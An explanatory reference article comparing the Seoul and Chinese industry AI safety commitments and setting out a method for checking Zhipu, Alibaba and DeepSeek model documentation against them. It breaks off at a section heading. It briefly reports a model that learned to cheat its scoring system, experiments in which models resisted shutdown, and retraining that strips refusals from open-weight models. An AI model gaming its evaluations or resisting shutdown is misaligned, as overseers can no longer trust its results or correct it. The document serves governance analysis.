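# Chinese AI developers' safety pledges and what their model documentation discloses

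## Who signed what, and which models are compared

Since 2024 a number of Chinese AI companies have signed public pledges about the safety of their models, and two of these pledges cover most of the large developers. The governments of the UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. In December of that year the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) published its own AI Safety Commitments (the Chinese industry commitments), with 17 companies as first signatories. Both are voluntary and carry no legal penalty, so the public mostly has to judge compliance from what the companies publish about their models.

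If a developer promised a test but published no results, an outsider reading its documents cannot tell whether it skipped the test or ran it and kept the results private. What a company promised, what it disclosed and what it may have tested without disclosing are therefore separate questions.

### Risks, models and documents

Frontier risk is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* repeats two examples from the statement that ministers agreed at the end of the Seoul summit: a model that helps malicious actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, and a model that can evade human oversight. Serious cyberattacks are another frontier risk. A frontier-risk evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities or tendencies like these, and a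 developer or an outside body runs it to judge the risk. For example, biologists might ask the model about the practical steps of growing a dangerous virus and judge from the answers whether a novice would get real help.

Content safety, by contrast, concerns whether a model refuses or avoids prohibited, offensive, biased or illegal output in ordinary use, and in China it is also strongly political. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample test questions linked to a national standard, some of which check whether a model recognises that advocating for human rights can threaten state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the Chinese industry commitments had input into the standards. A model could answer all of these questions correctly and still give good advice on culturing a pathogen, so a high content-safety score is weak evidence about frontier risk.

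Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as R1, which made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. Users can run R1 on private computers and retrain it until it no longer refuses requests, and DeepSeek cannot see or stop this. A company that serves a model only through its own website or programming interface can still add a filter after release or withdraw the model. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models.

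Developers describe their models in several kinds of document, which together make up the model documentation:

- A technical report is a long paper on how the developer built the model and how it performed. DeepSeek published one for R1.
- A model card is a short page that accompanies the download, for instance on the hosting site Hugging Face, with the model's size, licence and instructions for use.
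- A system card deals mainly with safety testing. OpenAI's card for its o1 model gave a "medium" risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- A release post is the company's announcement. When Zhipu launched GLM-5 in February 2026 it claimed coding scores close to those of a leading American model, a claim that, according to CNBC's *Zhipu leads rally in Chinese AI stocks, surging 30%* (2026), the broadcaster could not verify.

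Some developers also publish a supplement months after release. Any judgement about a model's documentation therefore needs a date.

### The three developers

Zhipu, a Beijing company that makes the GLM models, uses several names, which can make its documents hard to find. It signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai and the Chinese ones under its legal name, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology. China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) gives the company's overseas name as Z.ai, and its shares trade in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology. Zhipu aims its recent models largely at programmers. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026) notes that Zhipu marketed GLM-4.7 as a "coding partner" and designed GLM-5 to work as an agent, carrying out long, multi-step tasks by itself.

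Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen series. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, the Carnegie Endowment researcher Singer (2025) judged Qwen 2.5 arguably world-class at the time. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, lists Alibaba companies among the backers of two competing model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax. Both have signed the Seoul commitments, but Alibaba has not, and investing in signatories does not bind it to their pledges.

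DeepSeek is a start-up based in Hangzhou. Few people outside China had heard of it before it released R1, and ChinaTalk still calls it a "secretive" laboratory. Its main models have version numbers, such as V3, while R1 belongs to a line of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### The bodies behind the Chinese pledge

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, works with companies through an industry body, the AIIA. The two are hard to separate in practice. CAICT is the AIIA's secretariat, according to CAICT's own account of its work, reposted by the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025). CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the AIIA's secretary-general.

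This makes the Chinese industry commitments semi-official. Singer points out that in 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials drew up recommendations and an industry pledge that became the basis for later Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A signatory might reasonably expect the newer commitments to become a basis for regulation too.

According to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, CAICT also asked signatories to send it details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025. It wanted to use them to compile best practices for the industry. Companies could provide these details to CAICT without including them in their public model documentation.

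### The signatories

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen companies that signed in Seoul, only one of which, Zhipu.ai, is Chinese. Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, so the low number was not due to a lack of invitations. China's government did not sign the ministerial statement, so Zhipu's signature committed only the company.

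The list of signatories has grown once. According to a note in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the government added organisations on 7 February 2025, days before the next summit in Paris. MLex identified them as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. These additions bring the total to 20 signatories, three of them Chinese.

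| Company | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments (first list) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Yes, from 21 May 2024 | Yes |
| MiniMax, 01.AI | Yes, from 7 February 2025 | Yes |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | Yes |
| Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group, Volcano Engine (part of ByteDance), SenseTime, iFlytek, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, 360, China Telecom AI, China Mobile | No | Yes |
| Moonshot AI, Xiaomi | No | No |
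| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI | Yes, from 21 May 2024 | No |
| Nvidia, Magic | Yes, from 7 February 2025 | No |

Signatories of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) appear under their legal names, several of which are translated or transliterated in the English copy. DeepSeek's Beijing company is listed as "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research", MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu Technology" and 01.AI as "Beijing Zero One Everything Technology". A reader who searched that copy for "DeepSeek" would wrongly conclude that the company never signed. Concordia AI supports these identifications by naming all three companies among the 17 signatories, and Singer also counts DeepSeek.

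Zhipu has thus signed both pledges, while Alibaba and DeepSeek have signed only the Chinese one. Neither pledge is legally binding. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) still recorded DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as non-signatories in November 2025. Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on which severe risks they test for and what level of risk they will not accept. Zhipu therefore breaks its commitment if it publishes no such policy. Critics may fairly call the same omission by Alibaba or DeepSeek a gap, but it does not breach the Seoul commitments.

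Moonshot AI is the most notable company missing from both lists of signatories. The Beijing government's *Beijing Leads in China's Top 50 AI Companies List* (2026) names it alongside Zhipu in a ranking based mainly on company value, and Singer counted its reasoning model among the competitors to OpenAI's o1 in early 2025. Xiaomi, which makes phones and also develops AI models, is missing from both lists of signatories too. The AIIA called its 17 signatories the "first" companies to sign, so others may have joined since.

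### Later pledges

On 26 July 2025, CAICT and several research institutions released the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework (the July 2025 framework) in Shanghai. It is an expanded version of the Chinese text, with added language on international cooperation and on the misuse of AI in frontier fields.

It is disputed whether companies had to sign again. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this "second round of commitments". A reader commented on the article that there had been no second signing, only a plan for follow-up work. CAICT's account partly fits the reader's version, since it credits the launch to research institutions and think tanks, but it also refers to "signatory companies" without naming any. The safest reading is that DeepSeek's December 2024 signature stands and that its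 position under the July 2025 framework is unclear.

Some later pledges came from individuals or dealt with narrower subjects. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. His signature does not commit Zhipu to test or publish anything. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists no signatory from Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. In July 2026, Chinese internet companies signed a pact on AI agents, but it dealt with personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

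Leading developers endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the AI summit in India in February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the participants as Indian companies and global frontier AI firms. TIME reported that China was "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year. It therefore seems unlikely that a Chinese developer signed, though only the full list of signatories could rule it out. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a clearer case, because the six company leaders named in *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (央广网, China's national radio, 2026) all represent American firms.

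The most recent Chinese pledge involves one of the three developers, Alibaba. On 4 November 2026 it joined CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and others, 20 organisations in all, in issuing a self-discipline convention on AI agents. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that the convention provides for risk assessment, monitoring and emergency cut-offs in case an agent exceeds its authority or gets out of control. The concern about loss of control overlaps with frontier risk. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), much of the rest is about technical standards, consumer protection and wider adoption. Neither outlet names Zhipu or DeepSeek among the founders, but neither lists all 20. Models released before the convention cannot be judged against it.

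### Timeline

The model releases below are landmarks from each series, not a full list.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies, Zhipu among them, sign the Seoul commitments |
| 24 December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, endorse the Chinese industry commitments |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
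| 7 February 2025 | The UK government adds MiniMax, 01.AI, Nvidia and Magic to the Seoul list |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit, before which the original Seoul signatories were due to publish their safety frameworks |
| April 2025 | Alibaba releases Qwen3 |
| 26 July 2025 | CAICT and partner institutions release the July 2025 framework |
| July 2025 | Zhipu releases GLM-4.5 |
| 22 December 2025 | Zhipu releases GLM-4.7 |
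| 12 February 2026 | Zhipu releases GLM-5 |
| February 2026 | Developers endorse the New Delhi commitments in India |
| 29 September 2026 | Six American companies sign the White House accord |
| 4 November 2026 | CAICT, Alibaba and other organisations issue the convention on AI agents |

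## What the Seoul and Chinese commitments ask signatories to test and publish

The Seoul commitments have eight numbered clauses and a few definitions, while the Chinese industry commitments have six numbered paragraphs and no definitions. Signatories of both promise to test their models before release and to tell the public something about the risks. Only the Seoul signatories promise to decide in advance how much risk is too much, and to stop if they cannot keep a model's risk below that level.

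### The Seoul commitments

Every company that signed in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, so Zhipu had almost nine months. The UK government added MiniMax and 01.AI to the list three days before the summit opened, and its May 2024 text does not address companies that sign later. Shortly after the summit, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of such frameworks by the research non-profit METR, still listed all three Chinese signatories as having none.

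The promises cover only frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities "present in the most advanced models". On a strict reading, this exempts a model that is a few months behind the leaders, and the text does not specify who makes the comparison or on what date. A developer could therefore argue that a particular release was not a frontier model. Zhipu would find this hard to argue, given its claims about GLM-5's coding scores. The argument would also be a weak reason for not publishing a safety framework, since the introduction requires every signatory to publish one.

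In Clause I, signatories promise to assess the risks of a frontier model across its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. Companies should also consider the results of evaluations, whether their own or those of independent evaluators and governments. This wording encourages outside testing but does not require it. The commitments do not designate any test, so CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, overstates them when it describes the Seoul signatories as having promised to complete designated tests before release.

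Under clause II, companies set out the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, then check whether a model has crossed a threshold and how close it is to doing so. For example, a developer might decide that it will not accept a model that can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. It would have to explain how it chose that threshold, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and test whether the model has crossed it. The developer may express a threshold in terms of capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the context of use, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached it, so a promise to avoid "serious harm" would be too vague.

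Under Clause II, companies should define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home government where appropriate, and in line with international agreements that their home government has joined. China, Zhipu's home country, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in November 2023, as Singer notes. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, 27 nations agreed in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI help in building biological and chemical weapons. China did not join that ministerial statement, so Clause II does not require Zhipu to align its thresholds with that work.

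The company commitments do not mention weapons. They refer to "severe risks" and leave each company to specify which ones in its safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the published frameworks share capability thresholds for severe or catastrophic harm, evaluations of whether a model is approaching them, corresponding safeguards, and conditions for halting development. Chinese signatories therefore had many examples to follow when writing their own frameworks.

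Clause III requires companies to explain how they will choose and apply safeguards. Its two examples are changing a system's behaviour and securing unreleased model weights (the trained parameters). Neither helps much after an open-weight model is released, because security controls can't protect weights that are already public and users can retrain the model to undo the changes in behaviour. The text has no separate rule for open-weight models, so their developers face the same requirement to keep risk below the threshold but have fewer ways to correct a mistake.

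Clause IV contains the strongest promise. Companies must set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and may continue developing or deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. If no safeguard can achieve this, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". In the UK government's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, welcomed this promise to halt but said that regulation would have to accompany it. The promise applies only if a company has set a threshold under clause II.

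In clause V, signatories promise to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risk. In clause VI, they promise to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to that work, and to keep their internal governance under review.

Under Clause VII, the most important clause for readers of model documentation, companies promise public transparency about how they implement clauses I to VI, with two exceptions. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The exact prompts testers used to extract instructions for a nerve agent would fall under the first exception. An expensive private set of test questions might fall under the second. In either case, the company should still share more detail with trusted actors, including its home government, "as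 appropriate". Zhipu could therefore have shared results with the Chinese authorities without publishing them and still complied with the clause, provided an exception applied.

Neither exception easily covers the fact that a test took place. A company can say that it tested whether a model could help someone build biological weapons, who ran the test, and whether the model stayed below the threshold, without helping an attacker or a competitor. For clauses III to VI, which are mostly about processes, a signatory could reasonably reply that its safety framework already describes its methods and that it owes no separate statement for each model. That reply is much weaker for clauses I and II, in which the company promises to assess its models and check them against its thresholds. Saying nothing about severe risks when releasing a frontier model is therefore hard to reconcile with clause VII.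 However, a missing table of scores is not in itself a breach, and no clause mentions technical reports or model cards.

Clause VIII requires each company to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing risks and checking that it keeps to its framework. The phrase "if at all" means a company can comply by stating that no outsider was involved.

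The introduction adds a list of eight current best practices, which signatories also affirm. One is internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model do harm. Another is public reporting of a model's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses, which is the closest the text comes to requiring a model card. The rest include protecting unreleased weights, encouraging third parties to report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound.

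Signatories may change their approach as the science develops, but they promise to publish each change and the reasons for it. Dropping a threshold without disclosing it would break this part of the pledge.

### The six Chinese industry commitments

The Chinese signatories call their pledge a code of conduct and accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", so they have invited outsiders to check their documents. The China AI Industry Alliance text is also broader in scope than the Seoul pledge. It applies to AI models in general, so a company cannot avoid it by claiming that a model is not advanced enough to count as frontier AI.

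Under Commitment I, each company promises to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a specialised team to assess risks, and manage risk throughout development and deployment. It also promises "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", though the word "appropriate" leaves the choice of measures to the company. This promise, which has no equivalent in the Seoul commitments, is relevant to all three developers here because they release open-weight models.

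The same paragraph contains the closest Chinese counterpart to a threshold, a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines". A baseline could in principle work like a Seoul threshold, but the Chinese signatories do not promise to publish their baselines, justify them, or hold back a model that fails to meet them. They also do not say which risks a baseline should cover, so a company could reasonably set one for offensive language or leaks of personal data.

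CAICT's later advice supports this broad interpretation. Its 2026 report advises companies to set two kinds of limits when they develop a model. The first kind covers compliance, and the report's example is Alibaba's rules on personal information, content safety, model safety and intellectual property. The second covers frontier risk. Here the report recommends criteria for how much risk a company will accept, and cites OpenAI as an example. CAICT evidently understands frontier thresholds and thinks companies should have them, but it put this advice in a research report rather than in the pledge that companies signed.

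In Commitment II, the main testing duty, companies promise that dedicated experts will red-team their models before each release or update. Covering updates is useful because developers often release new versions of a model under nearly the same name. For large models, signatories prioritize safety and reliability in general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.

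These fields indicate that the drafters had in mind the harm that wrong answers can cause in places like hospitals and banks. Testing for such errors is worthwhile, but it differs from a frontier-risk evaluation. A developer that tests whether its model gives correct drug doses and refuses to recommend illegal investments can truthfully report that it has tested the model's safety in healthcare and finance, as Commitment II requires, without asking the model any questions about pathogens. The list of fields begins with "such as", so it doesn't exclude biological weapons or cyberattacks, but the signatories have not promised to test for them.

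Commitments III and IV cover data and infrastructure. Companies promise to detect data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or harmful material in the training data, and to encrypt operational data and control access to it. They also promise a plan for responding to incidents and regular penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on their own systems. Singer rightly considers these requirements more comprehensive than Seoul's. A penetration test checks whether a hacker could break into DeepSeek's servers, for example, but a reader could mistake it for a test of the frontier risk, which is that DeepSeek's model could help a hacker break into someone else's.

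Commitment V is the main publishing duty. Companies promise to disclose their safety governance measures and to give clear information about a model's capabilities, suitable fields and limitations. They also promise to inform the public of potential risks "through model documentation, service agreements, or others". The words "or others" give them a lot of room. A warning in the terms of service that the model may produce inaccurate answers, or a notice on a website, arguably meets the duty. A technical report that never mentions risk therefore does not prove a breach, and a critic would also have to check the company's other public documents.

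Unlike clause VII in Seoul, Commitment V has no exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive information. The Chinese signatories hardly need them, because they decide for themselves which measures and risks to describe and do not promise to publish their test results.

Commitment VI comes closest to addressing frontier risk. Signatories promise to assess the risks of "cutting-edge" applications, including agents based on large models and embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other physical machines). The risks listed are "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements", the last of which could include loss of human control, a standard frontier risk. However, "frontier" here describes new kinds of application rather than the most capable models, so a company could satisfy much of the commitment by studying bias in household robots.

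Under Commitment VI, companies also promise to share research findings transparently with the public. Reading this as a duty to publish red-teaming results stretches the wording, because the promise appears in a paragraph on research. A separate paragraph covers testing before release and does not require companies to publish the results. A company that issues a general paper on agent safety therefore has a good claim to have kept the promise, even if it reports nothing about the model it has just released.

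The Chinese pledge sets no deadline for any of its six commitments. It does not require signatories to set a threshold for intolerable risk or publish test results, and it does not name weapons or cyberattacks as subjects for testing. A company could keep every commitment without telling the public anything about frontier risk, so its silence on the subject does not show that it broke the pledge.

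### What the July 2025 framework changed

CAICT led the launch of the July 2025 framework on behalf of a newer body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes CnAISDA as a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its main job is to represent China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. It does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

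Commitments I to V are almost the same as in the earlier version. The English text now has "security and safety" in many places where it had only "safety", while the Chinese text of the new framework uses one word, 安全, for both. The companies' baselines, the fields for testing and the choice of documents for disclosure are unchanged.

The substantial changes in CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) are in the last two paragraphs. Commitment VI now includes a promise to study how people might abuse AI systems in frontier fields and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". Helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack would fit this description, though neither is named. In the new Commitment VII, on international cooperation, participants promise to join global discussions on AI safety, share their experience of identifying,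 assessing and controlling risks, and support public education and skills training.

The July revision also removed the references to agents, embodied intelligence and "uncontrollable elements" from Commitment VI. Elmgren and colleagues described the new version as putting marginally more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. That is right for misuse, but the July text is weaker than the December one on loss of control because it no longer clearly refers to that risk.

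This is surprising given CnAISDA's other statements. Elmgren and colleagues report that its founding document, from February 2025, calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Five months later, its members launched industry commitments that contain no threshold. Singer attributed the same gap in the December text to the Chinese government's wish not to appear to overregulate a technology it relies on for growth. That could explain the July text too, though there is no direct evidence of the drafters' reasons.

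### The dispute over a second signing

Elmgren and colleagues implied that other companies signed the framework in July 2025 and that DeepSeek refused. If so, the refusal would be a sign that DeepSeek's interest in safety had faded. The commenter who rejected their account of a second round added that DeepSeek had just taken part in the industry's disclosure exercise under the December pledge.

The documents tend to support the commenter. The framework's preamble lists the members of CnAISDA as the parties launching it, and these are universities and state-backed research centres, not companies. CAICT announced that it planned to put the framework into practice with "signatory companies" (签署企业) through disclosure and testing, but it didn't name them. They could easily be the companies that had already signed in December.

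CAICT's January 2026 report also suggests that no companies signed the July framework. It counts 22 signatories of the December 2024 pledge, five more than the original list, and says that 18 companies made disclosures in July 2025. The next sentence describes the July framework as something CAICT led and released, and gives no number of signatories. Since CAICT counted the pledge's signatories, it would probably have counted the framework's too if there had been any.

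This is inferred from what the sources leave out. Some companies may have endorsed the framework at the Shanghai event without CAICT recording it, and Elmgren and colleagues may have known of endorsements they did not list. On the available evidence, however, we cannot conclude anything about DeepSeek in particular from its absence from the July framework. The fair standard for all three developers is the December 2024 text, which they definitely signed. The promise on misuse in high-risk scenarios is a good indication of the direction CAICT wants the industry to take, but critics should show that a company made that promise before accusing the company of breaking it.

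### The duties side by side

| Subject | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Chinese industry commitments (December 2024) | July 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier AI only | AI models in general | AI models in general |
| Risk assessment | Across the model's life, including before deployment | Across development and deployment | Same as December 2024 |
| Testing before release | Assessment before deployment; red-teaming for severe and novel threats as a best practice | Red-teaming before release or update | Same as December 2024 |
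| Priorities for testing | Severe risks, which each company specifies | Reasoning and decision-making; industry, education, healthcare, finance, law | Same, plus study of misuse in "high-risk scenarios" |
| Weapons or cyberattacks by name | No | No | No |
| Limit on risk | Thresholds, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" baselines, with no duty to explain them | Same as December 2024 |
| Duty to stop | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | No | No |
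| Agents and loss of control | No specific mention | Research on agents, embodied systems and "uncontrollable elements" | Wording removed |
| Open-weight models | No specific rule | "Appropriate" safety measures | Same as December 2024 |
| Data and infrastructure | Security for unreleased weights; safeguards against insider threats | Detailed duties on data poisoning, encryption, penetration tests and incidents | Same as December 2024 |
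| Responsible staff | Roles, responsibilities and resources | A named leader and a specialised team | Same as December 2024 |
| Public documents | A safety framework; transparency on how the company carries out the commitments | Governance measures, capabilities, limitations and potential risks, in any suitable document | Same as December 2024 |
| Publication of test results | No explicit duty, but transparency covers risk assessment | No | No |
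| Grounds for withholding | Added risk; disproportionate loss of commercial secrecy | None given | None given |
| Role of outsiders | Company explains their role, "if at all" | General oversight by stakeholders | Same, plus international exchange of experience |
| Deadline | Safety framework due by the Paris summit, February 2025 | None | None |

### How far the Chinese pledge follows Seoul

Singer argued in January 2025 that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones, pointing to their similar promises and "sometimes identical language". He also saw a pattern of China creating its own versions of foreign ideas, which in his view those ideas need if they are to last in China. For example, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

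The wording partly supports him. In both texts, companies promise to red-team their models, report capabilities and limitations, and apply AI to the great challenges facing society. That last promise has little to do with safety, so its appearance in both is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the drafters in Beijing need not have taken it from Seoul. According to the UK government's announcement, the Seoul commitments built on earlier ones, including the voluntary commitments that American companies made to the White House in 2023. The eight best practices in the Seoul introduction closely follow that American list. Most of the language that the Chinese text shares with Seoul comes from these practices, and hardly any comes from the clauses on thresholds and halting, which were new in Seoul.

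Singer acknowledges that the Chinese text lacks red lines, but he overstates how similar the two pledges are on red-teaming. He writes that both promise red-teaming to identify severe threats, whereas the Chinese text promises red-teaming without mentioning severe threats. This difference is important for anyone looking for frontier-risk evaluations.

The China Media Project objects to Singer's view on different grounds. It argues that 安全 in Chinese policy means political security first, so similar words hide different aims. Its main evidence is the national standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released in March 2025. These require developers to guard against 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that they update every month. The standards also call for red-teaming,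 as the December pledge does. Companies had known about the standards since at least February 2024, well before they signed the pledge.

The researchers also put politically sensitive questions to models from the three developers. They asked Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek's R1 to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models praised the government's work and named no programmes. Qwen3 named some but also praised official initiatives.

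This is good evidence that Chinese developers enforce political limits on their models, but weaker evidence about what the pledge means. Neither core socialist values nor political content appears in the six commitments, and the fields listed for testing are practical ones. In the paragraphs on data and infrastructure, 安全 has its ordinary technical meaning of protection against leaks and intruders. The standards come from a different regulator than the ministry behind CAICT, and a developer must meet them before legally launching a model in China, whether or not it has signed anything.

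The China Media Project's argument is stronger as a warning about compliance. Nothing in the pledge prevents a company that has already run thousands of political and content-safety questions for the regulator from presenting that work as the safety testing it promised in Commitment II. Singer's reading identifies where some of the language came from, but it doesn't show that a signatory tested for frontier risks.

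Chinese testing bodies use the word for both purposes. Singer and colleagues found that these bodies' evaluations range from checking for output that might harm the national image to checking whether a model can advise on making dangerous chemicals. CAICT's 2026 report shows a similar range. It says the AIIA's safety benchmark examines content safety, data security and ethics, and helps companies stay within compliance limits. Its examples of tests for dangerous capability thresholds are METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an American industry body. But the 2025 revision of the AIIA's benchmark has a category for frontier issues, and the report discusses experiments in which models resisted being shut down. A Chinese developer that reports 安全测试 (safety testing) may therefore have run any of these tests, and only a description of the questions or tasks will show which.

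## How to judge a model document against a pledge

Checking a model document against a pledge takes six steps:

1. Choose the pledge that binds the developer.
2. Fix the release and its date.
3. Collect every version of the model documentation.
4. Search it in English and Chinese for each frontier risk.
5. Assign a disclosure category for each risk.
6. Ask which clause of the pledge the finding bears on.

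### The pledge and the release

Both pledges apply to Zhipu's frontier models, but only the Chinese one applies to Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models, in each case from the date the company signed. DeepSeek released V3 two days after the Chinese pledge appeared, so the pledge covers V3, but it would be unfair to expect DeepSeek to have added much testing in that time.

A model's release date can be hard to determine. Zhipu launched GLM-5 on 12 February 2026, but it had already offered the model anonymously, as "Pony Alpha", on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Zhipu describes this trial in *GLM-5* (2026), its technical report with Tsinghua University. Both pledges ask for testing before release, so the date of the anonymous trial, when outsiders were already using the model, is better for judging whether Zhipu tested in time.

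Readers should also not assume that one model's results apply to another with a similar name unless the developer explains why they do. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April and the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers a different model, on 5 May. GPT-5.5 Pro uses the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with extra computing power. OpenAI generally treats the GPT-5.5 results as strong proxies for Pro, but tests Pro separately where the extra computing power could change the risk.

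### Collecting and searching the documents

The collection should include the technical report with its appendices, the model card, any system card, the release post and any later supplement, in both languages. Saving a dated copy of each helps, because developers can edit a web page without notice. The GLM-5 report, for example, contains a benchmark score recorded on 15 February, three days after the launch, so a reader who looked only on launch day could not have seen this version.

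Neither pledge lists the risks to search for, so the reader needs a list from elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, provides one. It looks for tests in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming or misaligned behaviour, and manipulation of people. The Index also summarises a draft Shanghai standard that names malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and self-improvement, so most of the five areas are familiar in China too.

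The terms below are a starting point.

| Subject | English terms | Chinese terms |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | biological, chemical, nuclear, CBRN, pathogen, virology, uplift | 生物, 化学, 核, 武器, 病原体 |
| Cyberattacks | cyber, vulnerability, exploit, capture the flag | 网络攻击, 漏洞, 渗透 |
| Loss of control | deception, scheming, sabotage, self-replication, shutdown | 失控, 欺骗, 自我复制, 关机 |
| Manipulation | persuasion, manipulation, influence | 操纵, 说服 |
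| Testing in general | red team, risk, threshold, safety framework | 红队, 风险, 阈值, 安全 |

Each search hit needs to be read in context. In the GLM-5 report, for example, "hacking" and "exploitable loopholes" appear in a passage about making presentation slides, where the model had learned to cheat its scoring system. The phrase "system card" also appears, but it refers to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5. The Chinese word 漏洞 can mean either a security vulnerability or simply a loophole. A search can also miss text inside images, so the reader should check the tables and figures by eye.

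### The disclosure categories

The five categories below are this reference's own. Neither pledge uses them, and nor does the Future of Life Institute.

| Category | What the documents contain on a given risk | Example for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No mention, or only a general remark that AI can be dangerous | A sentence urging users to act responsibly |
| Capability score only | A relevant benchmark score, presented as a measure of performance | A virology score in a table of science results |
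| Testing asserted | A claim that someone tested for the risk, without a method or result | "Experts red-teamed the model for biological misuse" |
| Testing reported | A description of the test and its result for this model | The number of experts, the tasks, and how much the model helped |
| Testing tied to a release decision | A reported test, plus a threshold or other criterion and what the developer decided | The same, plus the level of help that would have required safeguards or blocked release |

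A document gets a separate category for each risk. The GPT-5.5 card reaches the highest category for cyberattacks, but the Future of Life Institute found no mention of manipulation tests in it. A single category for the whole document would hide this gap.

The categories measure how much a developer discloses, not how safe its model is. One developer may describe its tests of a dangerous model in detail, while another publishes nothing about a fairly harmless one. If a developer admits that it did not test for a risk, the reader should record the admission in words, because it is more informative than silence.

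Content-safety results belong in a separate column, since a technical report can contain many of them and still fall into the "nothing" category for every frontier risk. Some content-safety test sets include a few questions about weapons. If the developer reports a separate result for those questions, it can reasonably be counted as a narrow reported test, but an overall score should stay in the content-safety column because it doesn't show how the model handled them.

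Even a separate refusal score measures only how often the model declined to help, not how much it could have helped if it had agreed. That capability matters most for open-weight models.

### From a category to a clause

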